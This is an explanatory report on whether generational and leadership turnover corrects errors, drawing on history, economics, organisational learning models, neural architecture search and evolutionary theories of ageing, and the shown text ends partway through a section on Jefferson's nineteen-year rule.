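Opinions that change quickly can also change back. *Sexual morality*, an analysis of GSS data, shows opposition to same-sex relations falling by almost 50 points in 30 years and then rising a little after 2020. In Gallup's polls, support for same-sex marriage fell from 71% in 2023 to 68% in 2025, and among Republicans from 55% in 2021 to 41% in 2025. Some of the Republican decline may be due to people joining or leaving the party.

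### Would longer lives slow moral progress?

If societies depend on generational turnover to change their outlook, medicine that greatly extended life might hold them back. The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama has argued this for more than twenty years. Reason (2003), an American libertarian magazine, quoted him calling life extension "a perfect example" of a negative externality, meaning something that benefits the person who chooses it and imposes costs on others. Fukuyama, in *Against Life Extension*, gives the argument in more detail. Applied to moral progress, it has four premises:

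1. People's basic outlook settles by early adulthood and seldom changes much afterwards.
2. Societies therefore change their outlook mostly by replacing one generation with another.
3. Much longer lives would slow this replacement.
4. The outlooks of newer generations are, on the whole, better.

Fukuyama defends the first three. He worries mainly that societies would adapt too slowly as technological change accelerated, so the fourth is an addition that anyone who speaks of moral progress has to make.

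The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas welcomed mortality for a different reason. In a 1992 essay, which the Japanese philosopher Masahiro Morioka treats as a representative work on life extension in twentieth-century bioethics, Jonas argued that death makes room for births, and that each newborn sees the world for the first time. His argument applies even if old people stay open-minded, since a very open-minded 150-year-old still cannot see the world afresh. But it assumes that parents cannot settle in advance what their children will think, which might not be true of designed successors.

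One reply to Fukuyama is that old people's rigidity may be a product of short lives. Someone with five working years left has little reason to rethink everything, and an ageing brain makes it harder. Reason's article objected that research on ageing aims to make people "younger longer", so a healthy 120-year-old might be as flexible as a young adult is now. The panel evidence doesn't fit this reply very well. On several questions, lasting change had vanished by the age of 30, when people have most of their careers ahead of them and their brains are in good condition. A treatment that kept everyone biologically 35 might therefore preserve their opinions too. But nobody has studied healthy people with a century left to live, and some Americans did change their minds about same-sex marriage in their sixties and seventies.

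If adult life runs from 18 to 78 and the population is steady, half of all adults are replaced in 30 years. If people lived to 150, this would take 66 years, and opinion would move at less than half its present speed on issues where nobody changes their mind. The rise in acceptance of same-sex relations would have slowed less, because many people did change their minds. Between 1973 and 2018, cohort replacement would have contributed about 8 points instead of 17, and total acceptance would have risen by roughly 37 points instead of 47. This assumes the same change within cohorts, which would probably have been smaller if young people helped to persuade their elders.

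Birth rates also matter, as hiring did in American chemistry departments. A long-lived society with many children would still have plenty of newcomers. Fukuyama expects long lives and few children, which would leave hardly any newcomers, and he thinks pressure for change would have to come largely from immigrants.

Retirement ages and term limits can move people out of powerful positions while they are still alive. They would address much of the worry about long-lived judges, party leaders and editors, but would do little about voters, who keep their vote for life. A majority with settled views could also vote to abolish these rules.

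**Whether newer views are better.** Cohort replacement moves opinion towards whatever the young believe, and the young can be wrong. In 1931 Nazi students took control of Germany's national student union, well before Hitler became chancellor. In Fukuyama's own example, his father's generation trusted big government after the Depression and the Second World War, and a later generation lost that trust after Vietnam and Watergate. People still disagree about which of them was mistaken. A bankrupt firm's losses are some evidence that something went wrong, but the death of a generation is no evidence against its morals. Longer lives would slow the loss of good moral views as well as bad ones, including views held by people who remember a war or a dictatorship that younger people know only from books.

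## Rulers, dynasties and the fall of regimes

When one person or family holds most of the power in a country, a bad decision can harm everyone, and the ruler's death can end the policy. For three thousand years people have explained the fall of ruling houses as the removal of something that had gone wrong, though they have disagreed about what that was.

### Theories of the dynastic cycle

The kings of Zhou overthrew China's Shang dynasty in about 1046 BC. They justified this by claiming that heaven gives a virtuous family the right to rule and takes it away from a corrupt one. Later writers treated floods, famines and rebellions as signs that a dynasty was losing this mandate of heaven. Some emperors responded to disasters by publicly confessing their faults, so the doctrine left room for rulers to reform as well as for rebels to replace them. It couldn't predict much, because people often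 decided who had held the mandate only after the fighting, when they credited it to the winner and called defeated rebels bandits.

In 1377 Ibn Khaldun, a historian born in Tunis, argued that power rests on *asabiyya*, the solidarity that makes people in a group willing to fight for one another. Tribes in deserts and mountains need it to survive, so a poor tribe can conquer a rich state whose people have lost it. City life then weakens it among the conquerors. The founder knows what it took to win power, and his son learns it from him. The grandson only imitates their customs, and the great-grandson thinks his birth entitles him to obedience. Meanwhile the dynasty replaces its kinsmen with paid soldiers and raises taxes to pay for them and for its luxuries, until another tribe takes over. Ibn Khaldun put the usual life of a dynasty at three generations of forty years.

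Usher (1989) showed in *The Dynastic Cycle and the Stationary State* that a dynastic cycle can arise without any loss of virtue. In his model, rulers tax farmers and hunt bandits, both in their own interest. As the population grows, the farmers become poorer and the surplus per ruler shrinks. Suppose rulers would earn less than bandits once there were more than 18 million farmers. The despotism can last indefinitely if poverty stops population growth at 15 million, but if growth would stop only at 20 million, the rulers turn to banditry first and order breaks down. Deaths in combat strongly affect population growth in Usher's account, so anarchy can reduce the population until despotism is profitable again.

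Peter Turchin, a Russian-American scholar who builds mathematical models of history, also starts with population growth. At first there is enough for everyone, a phase that *Mapping out collapse research*, an article in the newsletter Existential Crunch, describes as cooperative. Later, labour becomes cheap and land expensive, so landowners get richer and elite families multiply. If they double in number while the high offices do not, half of the next generation cannot get one. Turchin calls this elite overproduction. Those left out have the money, education and followers to become dangerous rivals. The state also runs short of money, because it has more soldiers and officials to pay and impoverished farmers can pay less tax. Civil war eventually shrinks the elite, and a new cycle begins.

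| Theory | Error that the fall removes | When the fall should come |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate of heaven | A corrupt ruling family | Whenever its conduct becomes bad enough |
| Ibn Khaldun | Rulers who have lost their followers' loyalty | After about 120 years |
| Usher | None, since everyone acts in their own interest throughout | When the population passes a threshold, or never |
| Turchin | Too many claimants to high office, and an empty treasury | After two or three centuries |

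If these are cycles, the fall of a regime clears the accumulated damage only for a time. Each new regime inherits the conditions that ruined the old one, such as hereditary rule or a fixed supply of land, so the damage builds up again.

Many states also fall for reasons other than internal error. In the simulation in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, which includes Turchin's mechanism, only 30% of states collapse from within, and growing neighbours annex the rest. The largest empires all collapse from within, because few rivals are strong enough to conquer them.

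### Do states age?

Ibn Khaldun and Turchin both imply that an old regime is in more danger than a young one. Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that the risk of collapse did not depend on age in a sample of about forty empires. Haywood, in *Here today, gone tomorrow*, reports the same for the reigns of Chinese emperors between 221 BC and 1911. They ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years, the same as for listed North American companies. *Theories and Models*, a review of collapse research, also describes the view that institutions become safer the longer they last.

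*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) used a much larger sample of 324 states from between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and repeated the analysis on 291 political units from Seshat, a historical databank. Its method, survival analysis, calculates what share of the states that reached a given age ended soon afterwards.

If 30% of surviving states end in every half-century, whatever their age, then out of 1,000 states, 700 are left after 50 years and about 118 after 300. If the risk is instead 10% in the first half-century, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and 40% in each one after that, 900 are left after 50 years and about 109 after 300. The two groups end up with nearly the same number of very old states and differ mainly in how many die young.

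The real states resembled the second group. Their risk of ending rose steeply over the first two centuries and then levelled off. In humans, by contrast, the risk of death keeps doubling every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). Members of the team report in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the pattern held even when they left out dynasties, which tend to be shorter-lived.

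Two centuries is closer to Turchin's theory than to Ibn Khaldun's 120 years. Neither theory predicts the levelling off, but it could occur even if every state kept ageing, because the weakest states fall early and the sturdier ones remain.

The data have serious weaknesses. Kemp (2024) built the main sample in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* from historians' dates, which follow no common definition of a state's end. An end can mean a full collapse, a coup that installs a new dynasty, or a change of form such as Rome's move from republic to empire. Kemp also left out 30 political units because their statehood or dates were doubtful, including Venice and the Papal States, which each lasted about a thousand years.

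Missing short-lived states may matter more, because they leave fewer records and their absence would make young states look safer than they were. Kemp also required that a state be able to function without its ruler's charisma, which rules out some of those most likely to die with their founder. In the invented example, historians would have to miss about three-quarters of the states that ended within 50 years to make a constant 30% risk look like 10%. That is a large share, but perhaps not impossible for the ancient world. *Cliophysics*, a study of modern African countries, found that some political systems ran a high risk when new, then a lower one, and then a higher one again.

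Even if states do age, the statistics don't show why, as Scheffer said in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023). He added that different forms of government had much the same chances of survival. He suspects that older states recover more slowly from shocks. Early European farmers and the Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest recovered more slowly from droughts shortly before their collapses, but neither group was in the sample.

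It's also unclear how many of these endings corrected anything. Tim Lenton, one of Scheffer's co-authors, told the University of Exeter that some societies lived much longer because they had reinvented themselves during a crisis. If this kind of revision changes the form of government, as it did in Rome, Kemp's data can record it as a death. Regimes may also get little warning. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) models factions that choose whether to accept the status quo or rebel. In the model, a state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful, and so have no obvious reason to change course.

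### What one ruler's death changes

Economists can measure the effect of a ruler's death more precisely than that of a dynasty's fall. Rulers often lose power because the economy is doing badly, so a recovery under a successor may have other causes. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of illness or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths has nothing to do with the economy. They found 57 usable cases between 1945 and 2000, excluding assassinations.

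For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before it with growth in the five years after. Growth varies anyway, so they asked whether it changed more than usual:

J = average of (growth after − growth before)² ÷ (2σ²/5)

Here σ² is the usual variance of a country's yearly growth, and the divisor is the squared change that chance alone would produce. If leaders don't matter, J is about 1. In these countries σ was about 6 percentage points, so chance alone would produce a typical change of about 3.8 points. J was 1.31, which corresponds to a typical change of about 4.3 points. Jones and Olken calculated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 points to growth each year.

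The effect came from autocrats, for whom J was 1.62. Democratic leaders' deaths had no detectable effect. The changes were larger under autocrats who had no legislature or political party to restrain them. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% a year after his death in 1976. In Mozambique, output shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986.

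These recoveries were dramatic, but other countries did worse after a death. The average change across all 57 was practically zero, at −0.1 points. In a 2004 draft, Jones and Olken wrote that autocrats' deaths appeared to improve growth. They dropped the claim from the 2005 abstract, and the gain of 0.4 points after autocrats' deaths was not statistically distinguishable from the loss of 0.5 points after democrats' deaths. Nor did a leader's age or time in office predict whether growth would rise. These cases show no sign that rulers accumulate economic errors the longer they stay.

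A ruler's death is therefore more like a random draw than a correction. The successor to a terrible ruler will probably be better, and the successor to an excellent one will probably be worse, because most rulers fall somewhere in between. In terms of the Price equation, the entrants are on average no better than the people they replace. Choosing which rulers to remove would be better than leaving it to chance, but it is hard to know which ones to choose. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically significant.

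A ruler's death seldom changes the regime. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime outlived the ruler in about nine cases out of ten. The people around a dying dictator usually have a lot to lose from a power struggle, so they have a strong reason to agree on a successor.

A regime can survive and still correct some of its errors. Within weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. These successors had all served him, and some had helped run the terror, so the change did not require people with a different upbringing, only the absence of a man nobody dared to contradict. Somewhat similarly, outsiders moved into biomedical subfields after a star scientist died, though the stars had deterred them far more gently.

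Jones and Olken (2009) compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed, since the difference is often luck. A country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat was killed than after a failed attempt. They found no comparable effect for democratic leaders.

### Olson on stability and interest groups

The American economist Mancur Olson argued that long periods of stability can harm a country even under good rulers. His argument in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) starts from the fact that large groups are hard to organise. Suppose a tariff brings ten steelmakers 100 million coins and costs 50 million consumers 200 million coins. Each steelmaker gains 10 million coins and has a good reason to lobby for the tariff, while each consumer loses four coins and will hardly bother to object.

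Even small groups take time to organise, but once they exist they rarely disband. A stable country therefore accumulates cartels, trade associations and professional bodies that protect their members. A group with 1% of the national income bears only about 1% of the damage it does to the economy, so it can profit from a favour that costs the country nearly a hundred times what the group receives. Such groups also resist new technology and lobby for the subsidies that keep failing firms alive, which slows error correction in markets.

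Olson argued that war, occupation and dictatorship break up interest groups. He used this to explain why Germany and Japan grew faster than Britain after their defeat in 1945. Between 1950 and 1973, output per person grew by about 8% a year in Japan, 5% in West Germany and 2.4% in Britain. He also found that American states with longer uninterrupted political histories tended to grow more slowly in the 1960s and 1970s.

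The main alternative explanation for the post-war economic miracles is recovery. A country with bombed factories and a skilled workforce can grow quickly by rebuilding, whatever has happened to its lobbies. Rolf Dumke found in 1990 that the size of countries' wartime setbacks explained much of the difference in their later growth. Many Japanese ministries and German business associations also survived the occupation or soon reappeared, so the upheaval removed less than Olson's account requires.

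Later tests of Olson's theory have had mixed results. Virginia Gray and David Lowery measured interest groups in the American states directly in 1988, instead of inferring them from a state's age, and found little support for Olson. Jac Heckelman reviewed 25 years of tests in 2007 and concluded that overall they supported Olson more than they contradicted him. Many of those tests use a country's years of stability as a proxy for its interest groups, so they leave open whether the groups caused the harm.

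Olson argued that countries could weaken interest groups without a catastrophe, through free trade or by merging small markets into larger ones, because a national cartel can't easily control foreign competitors. Letting in new competitors can therefore have some of the effect he attributed to upheaval.

### What a fall costs

Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied 28 European states over 800 years and found that monarchs' natural deaths substantially raised the risk of civil war. The risk was lower where the eldest son inherited automatically. This rule reduces conflict because everyone knows who the next ruler will be, but fixing the successor in advance also means he isn't chosen for competence.

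Full collapse also destroys things worth keeping. When the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell around 1200 BC, the Greeks lost writing for about four centuries. Ordinary people may still have gained in some ways. Aeon's *The great myth of empire collapse* reports that Mycenaean kings had been about 6 cm taller than their peasants, and that men across the eastern Mediterranean grew taller after the Bronze Age empires fell. But survivors of a collapse may have more land each because others have died, so taller skeletons are poor evidence that the collapse was worth it.

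Rulers can govern worse when they expect to lose power. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, compared rulers to bandits. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, while a stationary one has an interest in leaving people enough to produce something next year. Suppose a ruler can collect 30 coins a year in tax, or seize land and cattle worth 150 at once, after which nobody produces anything. Seizing them brings in more if the ruler expects to last less than five years. Frequent turnover might therefore cause some of the misrule it is supposed to correct. Broadstreet's *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit* describes research showing that the reigns of Western European and Islamic monarchs, once similar in length, began to diverge in the medieval period, so rulers' security in power varies between political systems as well as between individuals.

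The successors may also repeat the error. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz found that more than half of the autocratic regimes that broke down between 1946 and 2010 gave way to another autocracy. By one count in *Power laws in the Roman Empire*, 43 of 69 emperors died violently, by murder, suicide or in battle. Romans got rid of many bad emperors this way over several centuries, but gave each successor similar powers.

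### Removing rulers without bloodshed

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper argued that political philosophers should ask how institutions can stop bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage. He thought that philosophers since Plato had been wrong to ask "Who should rule?", because that question invites answers such as the wise or the workers, and no answer guarantees good rulers. By his criterion, a country is a democracy if its people can remove the government without bloodshed, for example by an election, and a tyranny if they can remove it only by a successful revolution.

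The criterion doesn't require anyone to know in advance who will rule well, which helps because good leaders are hard to tell from lucky ones even afterwards. It also separates replacement from death. A party that loses an election can drop the policies that lost it power and return to office. Voters who dismiss a good government by mistake can restore it, whereas an execution is irreversible. Even a term limit, which removes good and bad leaders alike, leaves them alive to advise or criticise their successors.

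Unlike death from natural causes, losing an election depends on a leader's performance, but voters judge that performance badly. American presidents are less likely to win re-election during a recession, as *National Leadership and Economic Growth* notes, even though some recessions begin abroad or under a predecessor. An election also can't easily remove an error that most voters share. Popper claimed that elections make a government easier to correct, but he did not think that majorities were usually right.

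Peaceful removal has also been uncommon. Adam Przeworski counted 544 changes of power through elections between 1788 and 2008, and 577 through coups. Once an autocrat has blocked removal by elections, courts and party rivals, natural death is the only bloodless way his rule can end, and that would be gone too if he did not age. Elections satisfy Popper's criterion only as long as the winner can lose the next one. Hitler became chancellor legally in January 1933, and by July he had banned every other party.

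## Models of how much turnover is best

If some turnover corrects errors and constant turnover destroys knowledge, the best rate should be somewhere in between. History can't easily show where, because nobody can rerun a country or a company with a different rate of exit, but researchers can do this in simulations. The toy model at the start of this report fixed in advance how often newcomers were wrong. The best-known simulation is about how newcomers can also teach the people already there.

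### March's model of organisational learning

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes exploration, or trying new possibilities, from exploitation, or getting better at what one already does. March thought that organisations drift towards exploitation because its rewards come sooner and are more certain.

His simulated organisation has 50 members and faces a reality with 30 features, each of which is +1 or −1 at random. Each member has a belief about every feature, which can be +1, −1 or 0 (no opinion). The organisation also has a code, meaning its rules and received wisdom, with 30 entries that start at 0. Four things can happen in each period:

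1. Members learn from the code. Where a member's belief differs from a non-zero entry in the code, the member adopts the entry with probability p₁, the rate of socialisation.
2. The code learns from the members who are right about more features than it is. If it disagrees with the majority of them about a feature, its entry stays the same with probability (1 − p₂)ᵏ, where k is the number of these members who disagree with the code minus the number who agree.
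3. Each member leaves with probability p₃, and a recruit with random beliefs takes the vacant place.
4. Each feature of reality switches to the opposite value with probability p₄.

Suppose p₂ is 0.5 and five members are right about more features than the code is. If four of them disagree with the code about a feature and one agrees, k is 3 and the code has an 87.5% chance of changing its entry.

Nobody in March's model observes reality directly. The code improves only by copying well-informed members, whose mistakes it copies too. Rodan extended the model using March's original program in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* (2005). Rodan considered the idea that a suitably organised group can learn where isolated individuals can't to be one of March's most important and least emphasised insights.

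March simulated each combination of settings 80 times. Without turnover or changes in reality, the members and the organisation's code end up with identical beliefs, some of them wrong, and learning stops. Organisations that socialise their members slowly end up knowing more, because dissenters keep their views long enough for the code to learn from them. A mixture of fast and slow learners also does better than a uniform group with the same average speed.

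Turnover is another source of dissent. March found that moderate turnover made the code more accurate after 20 periods when socialisation was rapid (p₁ = 0.9). When socialisation was slow (p₁ = 0.1), turnover made the code less accurate, because members already disagreed enough and recruits left before they had learned much.

### Why less knowledgeable recruits help

A recruit's beliefs are random, so the average recruit is correct on 10 of the 30 features, wrong on 10 and has no opinion on the rest. Suppose the code is correct on 24. A long-serving member who has absorbed the whole code is correct on the same 24, so that member's beliefs can't improve the code.

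The recruit knows far less, but on average is right about two of the six features that the code has wrong. The code doesn't learn from someone who is right about only 10 features, so the recruit first has to absorb most of the code without losing those two correct beliefs. If p₁ is 0.5, each belief that differs from the code has a one in 16 chance of surviving four periods. After those four periods, between 4% and 5% of typical recruits will be more accurate than the code. The others will have become like everyone else or will still be catching up. In this model, turnover improves the code through a few half-socialised newcomers, and the average newcomer contributes nothing.

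The benefit is larger when reality changes. March gave each feature of reality a 2% chance of switching per period. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell to the level of random guessing, because once members all agreed, they could no longer notice a change. With 10% turnover per period, the code stayed moderately accurate.

This depends on two favourable assumptions. The first is that recruits hold random beliefs. March noted that turnover would be much less useful if organisations chose recruits who already resembled the code. The second is that the code can identify the better-informed members without error, whereas real organisations often struggle to tell who is right. If the code sometimes learned from confident people who were wrong, newcomers would bring in errors as well as corrections.

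### Exact solutions and extensions

In *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, Jo (2024) reduced reality to one question with two possible answers, so that he could solve the model with algebra as well as simulate it. In each period, a member adopts the code's answer with probability p, and the code learns from a better-informed member with probability q. His results resemble March's.

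Suppose the code and all members but one are wrong. The code learns the right answer with probability q. If it doesn't, the lone dissenter gives in with probability p, and otherwise the same thing happens again in the next period. The right answer therefore wins with probability:

q / (p + q − pq)

If q is 0.5, this is 91% when p is 0.1, 67% when p is 0.5 and 53% when p is 0.9.

Jo then studied an organisation with a single member. In each period, a recruit with a random answer replaces the member with probability u. If reality never changes, a recruit will eventually guess right and the code will learn the answer permanently. After that, with p at 0.5, the member is right 1/(1 + u) of the time, which is 99% for a turnover of 1%, 91% for 10% and 67% for 50%. In the long run, any turnover below 50% therefore does better than the lone dissenter without turnover, and a very small amount does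 best. But if recruits are rare, it may take a very long time to reach this result.

If reality changes, the best rate is no longer close to zero. Let v be the probability that reality draws a new answer at random in a given period, so that half of the draws change nothing. With p and q both at 0.5, Jo's formula for the best turnover is:

u* = [√(2v(v + 3)(3v + 1)) − v² − 3v] / (2 + 3v − v²)

| Chance of a new draw per period | Best turnover per period | How often the member is right at that turnover | How often without turnover |
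|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 93% | 50% |
| 1% | 11% | 81% | 50% |
| 10% | 26% | 61% | 50% |

When change is slow, the best turnover rate grows roughly with the square root of v, the rate at which the world changes. If the world changes four times as often, the best turnover rate about doubles. A period is the time in which a member has a 50% chance of absorbing the code. If that takes two years, 11% per period is between 5% and 6% a year.

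There are ways besides turnover to keep an organisation from agreeing too soon. Jo mentions versions of the model in which members forget some of their beliefs or learn directly from one another. In 2010 Christina Fang, Jeho Lee and Melissa Schilling modelled an organisation divided into small groups with a few links between them. It learned more than a fully connected organisation because separate groups could hold different beliefs for longer. An organisation with other sources of disagreement presumably needs less turnover.

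### Ageing evolution in machine learning

Google researchers used deliberate turnover to search for better neural networks. People had mostly designed the architecture, or layout, of image-recognition networks by hand. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that evolved architectures instead. The program kept a population of 100 trained networks. In each cycle it drew 25 at random, copied the architecture of the most accurate one with a small random change, trained and tested the new network, and added it to the population. It then had to remove one network to keep the population at 100.

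The usual method was to remove the worst network in the sample. Real and colleagues removed the oldest in the population, however accurate it was, and called this ageing evolution. They suspected it worked because accuracy scores are partly luck, since the same architecture can score differently each time it is trained. If 100 equally good architectures have scores that vary by about one percentage point, the highest score will be about 2.5 points too high. Under the usual method, a network with a lucky score could remain in the population for the whole experiment. It would have a 22% chance of being drawn in each cycle, so over 20,000 cycles it could become the parent of more than 4,000 others. Under ageing evolution, the same network leaves after 100 cycles, having produced about 22 offspring. Its architecture can survive only in its descendants, which the program trains and tests from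 scratch, so a lucky score isn't inherited.

Ageing evolution produced more accurate networks than the usual method in four of five small comparisons with different data or sets of possible architectures. The exception was a test with very short runs. In the two comparisons with the most possible architectures, every ageing run beat every run of the usual method. Real and colleagues also made up a puzzle in which the only difficulty was random error in the scores. Ageing evolution never did worse than the usual method on it, and did better as the puzzle got harder. They regarded this as circumstantial evidence and left their explanation as a conjecture.

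The best architecture from the search, AmoebaNet-A, was the first evolved architecture to beat hand-designed ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. This doesn't show that ageing was responsible, because the search also used a great deal of computing power, and reinforcement learning (a search that learns from rewards) reached similar accuracy more slowly.

Removing the best network also did little harm. The program recorded every architecture it tried and chose the final ones from that record, so an old network stopped having offspring but its design was kept. Retirement from influence can work similarly for people if their knowledge stays available.

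Later work is consistent with the explanation based on luck, but only indirectly. In 2019 Chris Ying and colleagues published the results of training about 423,000 architectures, so that researchers could compare search methods with little computation. Ageing evolution was among the best methods. Colin White, Sam Nolen and Yash Savani later found that a simple search that moved only to better-scoring neighbours did very well once they had removed most of the noise from the scores. If scores are reliable, there is less reason to discard a leader for being old.

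Researchers still use the method. *Hybrid-Quantum Neural Architecture Search for The Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm* (2025) justifies it by claiming that the search is statistically guaranteed to rediscover a discarded architecture or find a better one. That claim is too strong for a search of limited length, which is another reason for keeping a record.

### Did ageing evolve to make room?

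In the nineteenth century the German biologist August Weismann suggested that death had evolved to clear away worn-out individuals and make room for the next generation. The British biologist Peter Medawar objected that this was circular, because it assumes that old individuals are worn out, which is what the theory has to explain.

Most biologists now think that ageing is a by-product of natural selection, which becomes weaker late in life. Suppose accidents and predators kill 10% of a species every year and its members don't age. Only 12% reach the age of 20, and about 0.5% reach 50. A gene that kills its carriers at 50 therefore hardly affects how many offspring they have. Kowald and Kirkwood (2016), in *Can aging be programmed?*, describe three theories based on this idea:

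- **Mutation accumulation** (Medawar). Harmful mutations that act late in life build up because selection removes them slowly. A dominant mutation settles at a frequency of μ/s, where μ is the rate at which it arises and s is the damage it does to reproduction. If μ is one in 100,000, this is one in 10,000 when s is 0.1 and one in 100 when s is 0.001.
- **Antagonistic pleiotropy** (the American biologist George Williams). Selection can favour a gene that helps early in life and harms later. High testosterone, for example, may increase reproduction but also the risk of prostate cancer.
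- **Disposable soma** (Kirkwood himself). Energy spent on repairing the body isn't available for growth and reproduction, so the best amount of repair is always too little to prevent ageing.

None of these theories requires turnover to benefit anyone.

Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam (2015), in *Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection*, argued that selection can also favour shorter lives directly. In their simulation, consumers live on a grid of sites that contain a renewable resource, like predators among prey. A consumer can reproduce into a neighbouring site that has resources, or use up its own site and leave it empty. Each consumer also has an inherited chance of dying and leaving the resource for others. Its offspring's chance of such a death can be slightly higher or lower than its own.

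In one simulation study, limited lifespans evolved under every combination of resource growth and consumption tested. Long-lived mutants often did better for many generations, sometimes hundreds, but their descendants eventually exhausted their surroundings and lost out to shorter-lived neighbours. Under one typical set of conditions, a single consumer capable of programmed death took over a population without it in 2.4% of trials, compared with 0.014% for an invader that also lacked it. In several million trials, no consumer without programmed death took over a population that had it.

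Kowald and Kirkwood rebuilt the model and obtained the same result, but explained it differently. When a consumer dies, it leaves a resource that can spread into empty land, and the consumer's relatives can follow it. Death thus lets a family move, although individuals in the basic model can't. In a version where consumers could move, the chance of programmed death fell from about 13% per step to 2%. With very long moves, the little that remained depended on the mutation rate, which suggests that selection wasn't maintaining it.

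Werfel and colleagues themselves found that the effect disappears if consumers spread widely relative to the size of the space, but that it survives some local movement. The disagreement is therefore partly about how far real organisms move. Either way, the benefit in this model comes from sparing resources, not from removing outdated individuals, so the model offers little support for turnover as error correction.

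In 2011 André Martins simulated organisms whose offspring compete with established individuals for space, while a changing environment makes everyone less well adapted at each step. Individuals that died after about five steps outcompeted those that could live much longer, because new generations came faster and so useful mutations spread faster.

Kowald and Kirkwood found that the short-lived type's advantage depended on rapid change. When they stopped the environment from changing, the long-lived type won more than 95% of contests. In a later version by Joshua Mitteldorf and Martins, the short-lived type won only 4% of contests when useful mutations arose about once every 30 steps in the whole population.

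The advantage of early death also disappeared when the organisms reproduced sexually. Offspring could inherit a long lifespan from one parent and useful mutations from the other, and they outcompeted short-lived organisms. Selection favors early death only if the improvements it brings stay in the lineages that die early.

Kirkwood was defending a field that he had helped to found, but he and Kowald published their programs so that others could check them. They also point out that genetic screens of many thousands of animals have found no mutation that abolishes ageing, which would be surprising if ageing depended on a few dedicated genes. *Directional selection coupled with kin selection favors the establishment of senescence*, however, argues that ageing can evolve if selection keeps favouring change in one direction and relatives benefit from the deaths. *Atavistic Genetic Expression Dissociation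 (AGED) During Aging* lists programmed ageing and accumulated damage as the two main frameworks in current research. Most of the evidence still favours the by-product theories, at least for animals that reproduce sexually.

### What determines the best rate

A short calculation shows why the best rate differs so much between these cases. Suppose an organisation relies on one practice, and changes in the world make it wrong at a rate of v times a year. While it is wrong, the organisation loses L a year. Existing members discover and correct the mistake at a rate r. If a share d of the members is replaced each year, newcomers add h·d to the rate of correction, where h measures how often they know something useful that the incumbents don't. Replacing the whole membership once would cost c in lost knowledge. The practice is wrong for a share v/(v + r + hd) of the time, so the average yearly loss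 is:

loss = L·v / (v + r + h·d) + c·d

A little more turnover reduces the first term by L·v·h/(v + r + hd)² per unit of d and raises the second by c. The loss is smallest where the two are equal:

best d = [√(v·L·h/c) − r − v] / h

If this is negative, the best turnover is zero. In the first row below, the practice goes wrong once in 20 years on average (v = 0.05), members would correct it in about ten years (r = 0.1), a wrong practice reduces yearly output by 20%, a complete replacement takes 10% of a year's output, and h is 2.

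| Case | Best yearly turnover |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 15% |
| The practice goes wrong twice as often | 22% |
| Replacement costs twice as much | 8% |
| Incumbents correct mistakes twice as fast | 10% |
| Newcomers bring a tenth as many corrections | 0% |
| Newcomers bring half as many corrections | 17% |
| Newcomers bring twice as many corrections | 12% |

The best turnover rate rises with the pace of change and falls with the harm from losing knowledge. When change is very fast, however, the best rate falls as the pace increases, because a correction is out of date almost as soon as someone makes it. In this example, that happens when the practice goes wrong more than once a year.

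Turnover loses more output than it saves unless newcomers differ enough from incumbents. Beyond that point, the best rate rises as newcomers differ more, but eventually falls because a few unusual recruits provide all the correction needed. The organisation still gains from the greater difference, since its total loss is 2.8% of output in the last row and 3.7% in the first. An employer that hires people like its present staff may therefore get little from turnover, and could gain more by changing whom it hires than by replacing people faster.

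The earlier cases fit the formula loosely. Google's program kept a record of each network's design, so c was close to zero and the program lost little by discarding networks soon. In animals, h is small because most mutations are harmful and useful ones are rare. For real firms and universities, all five numbers are hard to measure, and they can affect one another, as when a powerful incumbent lowers r for everyone else.

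Even if an organisation knew its best turnover rate, its members might not want it. March pointed out that in a changing world a person gains from having a secure position while others come and go, since the newcomers keep the organisation's code up to date and the long-serving member has time to learn it. He expected people to seek tenure for themselves while trying to restrict it for others.

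## Term limits, sunset clauses and other planned exits

If people seek tenure for themselves, as March expected, it helps to decide before they arrive when they will leave. A planned exit is a rule that ends a term, law, charter or system at a set time or when a set condition is met, whether or not it has failed, so nobody has to win an argument with the incumbent. Thomas Jefferson wanted such rules for almost everything a government does.

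### Jefferson's nineteen years

In September 1789 Jefferson, then the American minister in revolutionary Paris, argued in his *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)* that no generation can bind the next, because the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". People may use it while they live, but may not load it with obligations that outlast them. Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, points out that this idea was common at the time. Jefferson used it to argue that such obligations should expire on a fixed date.

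Jefferson took a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon and imagined a society in which 23,994 people are born every year and die at the ages in the table. At any moment it has 348,417 members aged 21 or over, and half of them will be dead in 18 years and eight months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that a debt, a law or a constitution lapses after that time, because most of the adults who agreed to it have died.

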